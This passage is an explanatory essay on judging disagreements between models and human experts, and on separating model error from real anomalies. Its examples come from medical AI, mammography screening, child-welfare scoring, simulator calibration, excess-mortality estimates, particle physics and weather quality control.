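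Engineers at a self-driving car developer found hand-written checks difficult to maintain. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) reports that they struggled to specify every kind of error and to decide which flags were most serious. In the paper's newer system, an engineer only names quantities to check, such as an object's volume or speed. The system learns the usual values from existing labels and ranks unusual cases for review. It found up to 75% of the labelling errors in driving data, and its flags were up to twice as likely to be correct as those from hand-written checks. In one of the errors it found, human labellers had missed a truck within 25 metres of the car.

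This saves work, but the system learns what is normal from labels that may contain the same errors. Written rules avoid that problem, and researchers are still developing them for driving. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) proposes describing each traffic scene as a network of objects and their spatial relations, so that a program could compare it with the required behaviour while the car is moving, but the proposed comparison method is not yet suitable for real-time use.

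## When an expert and a model disagree on a single case, who is right?

A traffic-sign rule has a definite answer, but a clinician's opinion about a patient is an estimate, and so is a model's prediction. When they differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. How often it is the model depends on three rates:

share of disagreements in which the model is wrong = (m − b) ÷ (m + e − 2b)

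Here m is the share of all cases the model gets wrong, e is the share the expert gets wrong, and b is the share they both get wrong. If m and e are 10% and b is 1%, each is wrong alone in 9% of cases, so the model is wrong in half of their disagreements. If m is only 2% and the other rates stay the same, the model is wrong in 1 of every 10 disagreements. People rarely know these rates in advance, so researchers have to investigate actual disagreements to find out what caused them.

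### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from administrative records such as a family's past contact with welfare services. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was among the highest, the screen also displayed the label "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

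A technical fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

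Staff could do this because they heard the call itself and could look up the original records, which the fault had not changed. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers say it is unclear whether newer staff would do as well.

The 57% is harder to interpret. It is above the 45% of calls that staff investigated overall, but most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so many of the mislabelled cases were probably fairly risky anyway. The study can't show how many of them staff would have investigated without the label. It also measures staff decisions mainly against the recalculated score, which is only a prediction, and investigation outcomes are known only for families that staff chose to investigate.

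Some disagreements on the hotline may not have been errors. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out that a model trained to predict removal from the home measures only one kind of risk, and a family may need help even if the child can safely stay. They found cases that staff treated as high-risk but whose risk was missed by models trained on removals.

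### Why clinicians and software differed on opioid risk

Eguale, Bastardot and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Application to Classify Patients at Differing Levels of Risk*, looked for the reason behind each disagreement between clinicians and a commercial software program. The program sorts patients who take opioid painkillers into three groups: not high risk, high risk, and suspected or actual opioid use disorder (a form of addiction). Two clinicians reviewed the records of 60 patients from each group without seeing the program's classifications, then discussed any differences until they agreed.

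The clinicians' final answer matched the software's for 126 of the 180 patients (70%). Among the other 54, the software had rated the risk lower than the clinicians did for 41 patients and higher for 13. Three researchers then compared the software's reasons with the clinicians' and sorted the causes of the disagreements. Most disagreements had more than one cause.

| Cause | Software's rating lower (41 patients) | Software's rating higher (13 patients) |
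|---|---|---|
| Both had the same medication data but weighed it differently | 30 | 9 |
| Clinical notes held information the software lacked | 27 | 3 |
| Both had the same psychological or social data but weighed it differently | 17 | 2 |
| They weighed non-opioid medicines differently | 10 | 2 |
| The software had a bug | 5 | 5 |
| Only one side considered some other clinical information | 6 | 0 |

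The direction of a disagreement was a clue to its cause. Missing notes contributed to 66% of the model's ratings that were lower than the clinicians', but only 23% of those that were higher. Bugs, such as wrongly recorded dosage units, contributed to 12% of the lower ratings and 38% of the higher ones. It therefore makes sense to check the data feed early when a rating is surprisingly high, although 13 patients are too few to give precise percentages.

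Differences in judgement were more common than either bugs or missing notes. For example, clinicians did not regard depression as a risk factor if treatment had it under control. More data would not settle a difference like that, and neither can the study, because it treated the clinicians' answer as correct and did not follow the patients to see who developed a disorder.

### Cancers that only one reader noticed

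Breast screening provides a firmer answer, because a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either marks it as suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Three studies added AI software to this process. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 54,991 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,356 women at one German screening unit. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) had 260,739 women in its AI group, at sites across Germany. The table shows how many suspicious mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis, by who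 or what marked them.

| Study | Only the AI | Only radiologists | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 19 of 1,886 (1.0%) | 18 of 2,487 (0.7%) | 198 of 1,116 (18%) |
| One German unit | 10 of 861 (1.2%) | 13 of 1,041 (1.2%) | 92 of 362 (25%) |
| Sites across Germany | 204 of 2,233 (9.1%) | 20 of 8,032 (0.2%) | |

In the top two rows, about 99% of the mammograms that only one side marked did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. So the side that saw nothing suspicious was usually right, whether it was the expert or the model. This is mostly because cancer is rare in screening. At the single German unit, screening found cancer in 0.75% of all the women, so a mark from one side alone raised the chance of a cancer diagnosis only slightly.

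The two groups in the bottom row are not alike, so the row may favour the AI less strongly than it seems to. The software alerted a radiologist only when the radiologist had called a mammogram normal and the software had placed it among the most suspicious 1.5%. The 8,032 mammograms that only radiologists marked came from the 59% that the software rated least suspicious. The row therefore covers only disagreements in which the software's confidence was fairly high. The other radiologist may also have noticed some of the 204 cancers without an alert.

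The AI and the radiologists can also miss different types of cancer even when their counts are equal. At the single German unit, the AI found nine invasive cancers that both radiologists had missed, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The 13 cancers that the AI missed included four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

The percentages for disagreements are minimums, because most of these women had no further tests. In ScreenTrustCAD, the group discussion led to a recall for 14.2% of the women whom one radiologist alone had marked, but only 4.6% of those whom the AI alone had marked. Yet 22% of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled because of one radiologist. The radiologists may have been too quick to dismiss the AI's marks. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast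 Cancer* reports another explanation from the researchers, that the AI may have marked subtler signs. To find out how many cancers the discussions missed, the researchers planned to wait and see which women developed cancer before their next screening, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) used such follow-up data to test AI software on 257,671 old mammograms from Denmark. The researchers set the software's threshold so that it would find as many cancers as the first radiologist had, 1,301 of 2,041, but the two did not find all the same cancers. Of the 562 that doctors diagnosed between screenings, the AI had marked 139 and the first radiologist 39. Of the 1,479 found at screening, the AI had marked 1,162 and the first radiologist 1,262.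 The second comparison is biased in the radiologist's favour, because a cancer counted as found at screening only if the radiologists' process had found it. The AI would also have recalled 3,369 more women than the first radiologist without finding more cancers in total.

A disagreement is more informative where the condition is common. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* examined lesions that radiologists already considered suspicious. Of the 16 lesions that the radiologist graded as low suspicion but the AI scored high, 7 were cancer. Of the 41 that the radiologist graded higher but the AI scored low, 8 were cancer. These numbers are small, but both rates are far above the 1% seen in ordinary screening.

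### When the experts' answers were wrong

In physics, people can sometimes settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from specialists. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but the specialists then re-examined those problems and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with GPT-6 Astra's answer, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

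Two problems left a convention unspecified, so answers could differ without either side being wrong. The researchers changed the marking to allow for this.

When other models disagreed with the same specialists, the models were usually the ones in error. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, solved only 21 of the 50 problems. In one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, both GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas from a paper on five dimensions without adapting them. The formula at the start of this section implies that a disagreement is a good reason to recheck the expert if the model rarely errs, but usually not if the model is weak.

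Rechecking only the disagreements also misses any mistake that GPT-6 Astra shared with a specialist, so the model's wrong answer would have counted as correct. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

### Why the expert should answer first

If the heating engineer sees the model's prediction of 40 units for the farmhouse before giving an estimate, the engineer might say 70 instead of 90. With the same uncertainty of 10, the discrepancy score falls from 5 to 3. The score no longer exceeds the usual threshold, so the warning disappears even though the model has not improved.

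Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite available evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to overlook a problem because the computer gave no alarm. Airline pilots in highly automated cockpits are a well-known example. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made the bias worse and accountability to others reduced it.

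The hotline provided an accidental test of this bias. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Part of the rise may reflect the effort of getting a supervisor's approval, but either way, decisions made after seeing the score were no longer independent of it. The influence had limits, though, because staff did not simply follow faulty scores. When the correct score called for the label, they were about equally likely to investigate the case whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

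That is encouraging, but it comes from one office where staff had good independent information. Results may be worse for unfamiliar inputs, where people's help matters most. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, who found that people tended to rely too much on an algorithm on out-of-distribution cases.

Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than they are. This is known as algorithm aversion, and it would produce disagreements that depend more on the expert's opinion of computers than on the case.

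The screening studies show several ways to keep a radiologist's opinion independent of the AI's. At the single German unit, radiologists could not see the AI's result until the group discussion. In the nationwide study, the alert for a suspicious mammogram appeared only after the radiologist had called it normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts. But the same software also labelled mammograms "normal" before anyone had read them, and radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these, compared with 67 seconds on the others. Normal mammograms may be quicker to read anyway, and the study had no reading times without AI for comparison. Still, a radiologist who has seen the label is a weaker check on it.

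The person who settles a disagreement should also be independent. In the Danish programme, a senior radiologist settled each dispute after seeing both earlier decisions, and had sometimes done the second reading too. The final decision matched the second reader's in 61% of disputes and the first reader's in 44%, with a small share matching both. Second readers were usually more senior, so their higher rate of agreement may reflect skill as well as the lack of independence.

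An independent opinion can be useful even if it is less accurate than the model. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues studied predictions of which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their model was more accurate than the medical experts, who tended to overestimate the risk, but adding a learned version of the experts' judgement to its inputs made the model more accurate still. The researchers' analysis suggests that the gain is small when the two sources are strongly correlated or the experts' judgement is very poor, and larger when the sources diverge more. When they do diverge, combining the two answers may be better than choosing one.

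### When experts disagree with one another

If another expert would have agreed with the model, the disagreement depends as much on the choice of expert as on the model. In the opioid study, the two trained clinicians gave the same answer for 70% of the patients before discussing them. The software matched their final answer equally often, so it would be wrong to treat all 54 of its mismatches as clear errors.

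The decision to send an alert depends on a simpler question, whether the patient has any raised risk, and the software did slightly worse on it. The clinicians agreed with each other for 88% of patients, and the software agreed with their final answer for 82%.

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

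If two doctors agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) shows how such differences carry over into models. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another database. The average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255. Sixty records are very few to train on, so some of this disagreement probably comes from the training rather than the consultants. Even so, a hospital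 that used one of these models to check another system would get different flags depending on which consultant's grades the model was trained on.

A majority vote did not solve the problem, and no consultant stood out as the most trustworthy. The researchers usually got the best models by combining grades only from consultants whose grading a model could learn to reproduce. This excludes inconsistent graders, but it could keep a consultant who consistently applied a mistaken rule.

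When several experts answer separately and all contradict the model, the disagreement deserves more attention than one expert's objection, but it doesn't prove the model wrong. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that no one can rule this out from the records alone.

### What agreement hides

Suppose a model and an expert each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. The model will be wrong and the expert right on another 9%, so checking every disagreement would reveal 90% of the model's errors. If their errors overlap more, and both are wrong on 6% of cases, checking every disagreement would reveal only 40% of the model's errors.

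| Both wrong | They disagree | Model errors revealed | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 6% | 8% | 40% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The model and the expert are equally accurate in every row, but the rows differ in how often they make the same mistakes. As they share more mistakes, they disagree less often. Their agreement also becomes less trustworthy, though the drop in disagreement may look like an improvement.

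In practice, radiologists and AI miss many of the same cancers. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers in South Korean women who had already had cancer in the other breast. On the mammograms, the AI and the radiologists both detected 205 of the cancers, the AI alone detected 66, the radiologists alone detected 38, and both missed 145, which doctors found by other means, such as ultrasound. Comparing the AI with the radiologists would therefore have revealed only 38 of the 183 cancers the AI missed, or 21%. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 85 cancers instead of 145.

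*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows the same pattern on a larger scale. With the threshold set so that the AI rated 90% of mammograms negative, it missed 7% of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 62% of the 1,812 diagnosed between screenings. Some of the cancers found between screenings may have been invisible or not yet present when the women had their mammograms, in which case a second opinion based on the same image could not have helped.

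False alarms overlap much less. At the single German unit, the AI or the radiologists marked 2,149 mammograms that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, but both marked only 270 of these (13%). Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports the same 13% overlap in another study. Comparing the two readers therefore catches false alarms better than missed cancers. A hospital that reviews only disagreements will see many false alarms and may underestimate the number of missed cancers.

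### When the model has learned the expert's opinion

Errors can also overlap because the model learned from the expert, much as a surrogate model reproduces the errors of the solver it was trained on. In hospitals, this can happen unintentionally, because medical records describe what doctors did as well as how patients were.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how much a model can predict from doctors' actions alone. They used billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The records list the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received, but not the test results. The researchers trained models on first-day charges and basic facts such as age, and compared these models with published ones that had used full medical records, including vital signs, notes and test results.

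| Outcome | AUC, first-day charges | AUC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

A model can do this because a doctor's order reveals a suspicion. For example, doctors order a troponin test when they think a patient may be having a heart attack, so the order alone suggests danger. In a study of white blood cell counts, patients with abnormal counts were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients whose counts were normal but taken at unusual times, such as the middle of the night. A doctor being worried enough to order the test then was a better predictor of survival than the test's result.

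The comparison does not prove that the full-record models depend on doctors' suspicions. The two sets of models came from different hospitals, and a model with access to vital signs may reach a similar AUC without relying on those suspicions. Treatments on the bill also partly reflect how ill a patient is. But a high AUC does not show that a model's predictions add anything to what the doctor already knows.

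If a model relies on which tests the doctor ordered, its agreement with the doctor is weak evidence that they are right. When the doctor wrongly suspects a heart attack and orders the usual tests, the model may predict a high risk because of those tests, and the doctor may take this as confirmation. When the doctor misses a heart attack and orders no tests, the model may predict a low risk. In both cases the model repeats the doctor's mistake, so there is no disagreement to reveal it.

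A disagreement can be misleading too. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a disease, the result is normal, and the doctor rules the disease out. A model that uses the fact that the test was ordered, but not its result, may still predict a high risk, and the doctor may then order more tests to find out why.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a hospital could compare a model that predicts risk from a doctor's actions with one that predicts it from the patient's scan. If the doctor's actions after a lung scan imply a low risk but the scan model predicts a high one, either the doctor has overlooked something, such as a blood clot, or the scan model is wrong. This check works only if the scan model was trained on something other than the same doctors' opinions, such as diagnoses that later tests confirmed.

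## How can model error be told apart from a real phenomenon?

Suppose a gas company compares its heating model's predictions with an engineer's estimates for 10,000 homes. Something unusual, such as a gas leak, is happening in 100 of them, and the comparison flags 90 of those. It also flags 3% of the other 9,900 homes because the model is wrong and another 2% because the engineer is wrong.

| Cause of the flag | Homes | Share of all flags |
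|---|---|---|
| Real anomaly | 90 | 15% |
| Model error | 297 | 51% |
| Expert error | 198 | 34% |
| Total | 585 | 100% |

Only about 15% of the flagged homes are anomalous, even though the comparison finds 90% of the anomalies and flags just 5% of ordinary homes. Ordinary homes outnumber anomalous ones by 99 to 1, so that 5% still accounts for most of the flags. If only 10 homes were anomalous and the rates stayed the same, under 2% of the flagged homes would be anomalous.

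With a higher threshold, a larger share of the flags would be real, but the company would miss more anomalies. If it flagged 70 of the 100 anomalies and 1% of the ordinary homes, 70 of the 169 flags (41%) would be real, and it would miss 30 anomalies instead of 10.

The company can investigate a random sample of its flags to estimate what share are real anomalies. To estimate how many anomalies it missed, it would also have to visit homes that weren't flagged.

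### One gap, several possible causes

Statisticians who fit simulators to measurements have an equation for this problem. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed it in 2001, and *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) writes it as

y(x) = η(x, φ) + δ(x) + ε

or, in words,

observation = simulator + discrepancy + noise

Here x stands for the measurement conditions, φ for the simulator's unknown settings, and ε for random measurement error. The discrepancy δ is the systematic gap between the simulator and reality that remains even when φ has its true value. Because nobody knows the true φ, δ can't be measured directly, unlike the gap between a model and an expert.

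Anything the simulator leaves out ends up in δ, whether it is a known effect that the programmers ignored or one that nobody has discovered. But a wrong value of φ also makes the simulator miss the observations, and the observations show only the combined effect of the two.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, illustrate this with a simple machine that turns effort into work. Their simulator assumes that

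work = θ × effort

where θ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives the true relationship as

work = 0.65 × effort ÷ (1 + 0.05 × effort)

For small efforts, the real machine behaves almost exactly like the simulator with θ = 0.65. At an effort of 4, the machine delivers 2.17 units of work, while the simulator predicts 2.6.

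Fitting a straight line that ignores friction to accurate measurements at efforts from 0.2 to 4 gives a slope of about 0.57. More measurements in that range would shrink the stated uncertainty around 0.57 without moving the estimate towards the true value of 0.65. This is why Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan warn that ignoring the discrepancy can make estimates both biased and overconfident.

Adding δ to the equation allows for the missing friction, but the measurements still can't determine θ:

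| Effort | Work delivered | δ if θ = 0.65 | δ if θ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.113 |

Both values of θ reproduce the measurements exactly. At an effort of 4, for example, 0.65 × 4 − 0.433 and 0.57 × 4 − 0.113 both equal 2.167. Any other θ would also reproduce the measurements, given a different δ. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) notes that this is generally true of such models and can lead to unreasonable estimates.

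Prior knowledge can narrow the choice of θ. Friction can only use up work, so δ can't be positive, which rules out θ = 0.57. At an effort of 0.2, the machine delivers 0.644 units of work per unit of effort, so θ must be at least 0.644. It could still be 0.8 if friction were large. To exclude that, an engineer also has to know that friction hardly matters when the load is light. In that case, θ is the slope of the true curve at its start, which is 0.65. Noisy measurements would make these limits less precise.

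Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan got a similar result when they treated δ as an unknown smooth curve. Their predictions within the range of the data were correct, but they recovered the true efficiency only when they supplied realistic information about δ. *Physical Parameter Calibration* points out that this information included strong conditions on how quickly δ changes, which are hard to obtain in practice.

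Whether 0.57 is a mistake depends on its use. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* distinguishes physical parameters, which have a meaning in the real system, from tuning parameters, which only help to build the model. If the simulator has no term for friction, 0.57 is useful as a tuning parameter, because at an effort of 4 it predicts 2.28 units of work, which is closer to the true value than the 2.6 that 0.65 predicts. But it would be wrong to report 0.57 as the machine's efficiency, because the value also compensates for the missing friction.

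### A baseline that turned down

Excess deaths are the deaths recorded in a period minus the number expected if nothing unusual had happened. The expected number can only be estimated, and any error in the estimate causes an error of the same size in the excess.

In May 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) published an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, well above earlier estimates. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), the modelling team's account, attributes the error to a combination of the data and the method.

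The WHO adjusts a country's recorded deaths when it thinks some are missing. For Germany, it had scaled up the deaths for 2016 to 2018, which made deaths appear to dip in 2019. The WHO team then fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and extended it into 2020 and 2021. The curve followed the dip, so the estimate of expected deaths was too low and the estimate of excess deaths was too high.

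The table below illustrates this with invented figures, in thousands of deaths. The second row raises the first three years by 3% and then extends the fall seen between 2018 and 2019, as an overly flexible curve might.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Expected 2020 | Expected 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 900 | 910 | 920 | 930 | 940 | 950 |
| After scaling up | 927 | 937 | 948 | 930 | 912 | 894 |

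If 980,000 people then die in each of the next two years, the first row gives an excess of 40,000 + 30,000 = 70,000 deaths, and the second gives 68,000 + 86,000 = 154,000.

When the team used the unadjusted deaths and a straight-line trend, its estimate for Germany fell by 37%, to 122,000. Germany records about a million deaths a year, so an error of roughly 4% in the expected deaths had raised the excess by 60%. The stated uncertainty did not cover this error, as the first estimate's 95% interval started at 161,000 and the second's ended at 143,000.

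An expert quoted by the Science Media Center blamed the model for sometimes following 2019 too closely instead of the medium-term trend. The team agrees that a spline can be sensitive to the last year before the pandemic. But it reports that a spline and a straight line gave similar results for Germany when fitted to the unadjusted deaths, which suggests that the scaling caused most of the error.

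The pandemic did kill many people in Germany, so the error was in the size of a real phenomenon, not in whether it existed. The error still affected comparisons between countries. According to the University of Washington, the correction moved Germany's excess death rate below those of the United Kingdom and Spain. Jon Wakefield, who led the modelling, said the team noticed a problem "almost straight away".

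### When the simulation of known physics is imperfect

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, look for new particles by comparing collisions with what known physics predicts, so an error in the prediction can look like a new particle.

D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2021), in *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine*, studied this risk with simulated data, so their results are not cases of real false discoveries. In their method, a neural network compares the measured collisions with a large reference sample that represents known physics. It looks for any adjustment to the reference that would make it fit the measurements better. The score is

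t = 2 × ln(likelihood with the network's adjustment ÷ likelihood under known physics)

In the simplest example, the network has 13 adjustable numbers. If the reference is perfect and there is no new physics, t averages about 13, because the network always fits some of the noise.

The reference is never perfect, partly because nobody knows exactly how the detector responds. The example has 2,000 expected collisions and one measured quantity, x, with high values much rarer than low ones. About 2,000 × e^(−5) ≈ 13 collisions should have an x above 5. If the detector reads 15% too high, about 2,000 × e^(−5 ÷ 1.15) ≈ 26 collisions will have readings above 5. A physicist who trusted the calibration would see about twice as many high readings as known physics predicts.

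D'Agnolo and colleagues correct for this by fitting the data twice. Both the network and the calibration can change in the first fit, but only the calibration can change in the second, within limits set by separate measurements. They subtract the second fit's improvement from the first's, which leaves only what a calibration error can't explain. They tested this on data without new physics in 15 settings, with calibration uncertainties of 5% to 15%. The scores clearly departed from the expected distribution in every setting without the subtraction, and in none with it.

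The correction became unreliable when the simulated calibration error was much larger, with the detector reading 1.8 times too high. One dataset with no new physics scored 217. It contained collisions with x above 13, while the highest x among the 200,000 reference collisions was about 11. Because the reference sample had no comparable collisions, the network treated these as highly anomalous.

The separate calibration measurements can also be wrong. When D'Agnolo and colleagues shifted one of them by five times its stated uncertainty, they typically found a discrepancy of about 3 standard deviations from known physics, even though the main data followed known physics. Physicists would usually treat a discrepancy of that size as an interesting hint but not a discovery.

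Allowing for calibration errors makes some real phenomena harder to find. A new particle can produce a narrow peak in the data, which a calibration error can't do because stretching a smooth curve does not create a peak. The method found such peaks about equally well however large the calibration uncertainty was. But a broad excess of high readings resembles a calibration error, and the method became much worse at detecting such an excess as the uncertainty grew.

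In some searches, physicists can't simulate known physics well enough to make a reference sample. Yi, Alison and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Search for New Physics in the Presence of Imperfect Background*, work on collisions that produce four jets (sprays of particles), all of which appear to come from bottom quarks. As an imperfect substitute for a simulation, they use collisions in which only three of the four jets appear to. A traditional calculation then estimates how many four-quark collisions known physics should produce in the region where a signal might be:

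expected = substitutes in the region × four-quark collisions elsewhere ÷ substitutes elsewhere

If the region contains 200 substitutes, and there are 5,000 four-quark collisions and 10,000 substitutes elsewhere, the expected number of four-quark collisions in the region is 200 × 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100. If physicists observe 130, the extra 30 might come from new physics. But this estimate assumes that known physics produces the two kinds of collision in the same proportion everywhere. If physicists choose the region because it has unusually many four-quark collisions, the proportion there is high because of how they chose it, and the estimate of 100 is too low.

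To avoid this, Yi and colleagues blur the data by adding random noise. Blurring preserves gradual changes in the proportion but spreads out a narrow cluster of collisions, so they look for a signal where blurring makes a large difference. In simulated collisions, this concentrated the signal without biasing the estimate of known physics.

The method works only if a real signal is more sharply concentrated than the substitute's errors. This assumption relies on prior knowledge of the discrepancy's shape, like knowing that friction hardly affects a lightly loaded machine. If a new particle produced a broad, gradual excess, an analyst using the method could mistake it for a flaw in the substitute.

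### Storm reports that looked like errors

People can also make the opposite mistake and discard evidence of a real event. Weather centres compare each new observation with a short-range forecast before using it, because some observations are badly wrong. From March to May 2007, for example, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above 0 °C with a minus sign.

*On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) describes the check that the European weather centre used until 2009. It typically rejected a surface air pressure reading if it differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals (hPa), or six standard deviations. This worked well in ordinary weather, but a forecast can be wrong by more than 4 hPa near the centre of a severe storm.

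Two such storms, Lothar and Martin, hit Europe on 26 and 27 December 1999. During Martin, the check rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, both at the time and in ERA-Interim, a later reconstruction of past weather. People examined the readings by hand and found that all those from France were correct. Without the rejected readings, the reconstruction placed the storm too far east.

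Comparing neighbouring weather stations could have shown, independently of the forecast, that the readings were real. France and Germany have many stations close together, and neighbouring stations reported similar pressures. A faulty barometer in one town does not affect the barometer in the next. The check did not use this agreement because it compared each reading with the forecast separately.

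Tavolato and Isaksen examined 18 months of gaps between forecasts and observations. Large gaps were far more common than in a bell curve, so a gap of six standard deviations was weaker evidence of an error than it seemed. They expected gross errors to appear as a scatter of values unrelated to the forecast, but few types of observation showed this pattern.

Since September 2009, the centre has used a rule called the Huber norm for many types of observation. To reconstruct the current weather, the computer looks for the state of the atmosphere with the lowest total penalty for disagreeing with the observations and the forecast. For an observation that is z standard deviations away,

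penalty = z² ÷ 2, if z is between −c and c

penalty = c × |z| − c² ÷ 2, otherwise

The cut-off c depends on the type of observation. If c is 1, a gap of 8 standard deviations has a penalty of 7.5 instead of 32. An observation far from the forecast can therefore still influence the result without dominating it. This made it safer to accept unusual readings, so the centre relaxed its limit for rejecting them from about 5 standard deviations to about 15. The new limit still excludes absurd values, such as a temperature of absolute zero. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) says that the change helps most in extreme events, where the forecast is more likely to have misplaced a storm or made it too weak.

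In the reconstruction of Martin with the new rule, every pressure reading had at least 16% of its normal weight, and the storm's centre moved west to the position indicated by the station readings. The improvement for Lothar was smaller. The lowest pressure measured at any station was 962.4 hPa, compared with 978.0 in the old reconstruction and 976.9 in the new one. A finer grid lowered the reconstructed value to 974.3. Rejecting good readings therefore caused only part of the error, and the grid was also too coarse to represent such a small storm.

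The new rule made little difference in ordinary weather. Over three months in 2008, it slightly improved results in the Northern Hemisphere and had no clear effect in the Southern Hemisphere.

### The ozone hole, in legend and on record

The Antarctic ozone hole is a famous example of a real event that scientists rejected as an error. In the usual story, NASA's software threw out low ozone readings from a satellite, and nobody at the agency noticed until British scientists published ground measurements in May 1985.

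The story is partly true. The software calculated ozone by comparing satellite measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose ozone totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. According to Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), it flagged everything below 180 units.

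But the software kept the flagged readings, and the NASA team did notice them. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives an account from inside NASA. Data processing was running about nine months late, so the team didn't process the October 1983 readings until June 1984 (Schmidt says August). They soon saw that something was wrong over Antarctica and quickly ruled out a satellite fault.

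Next, the team looked for an independent measurement. A ground station at the South Pole had reported about 300 units for October 1983, a normal value and roughly twice the satellite's. The ground readings were wrong, although the difference made the satellite look wrong. Schmidt reports that someone had read the wrong channels on the ground instrument, and the station's scientists withdrew the readings in 1986. In October 1984, the station had sent new readings directly to NASA, and these agreed with the satellite's.

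In December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared, the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference, where it presented a map of the ozone hole in August 1985.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, so their account deserves some caution. The conference summary is stronger evidence than their memories, and Schmidt's article links to a copy. Joe Farman, who led the British work, complained in an interview that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged data, but he also said NASA knew about the low ozone before his paper came out.

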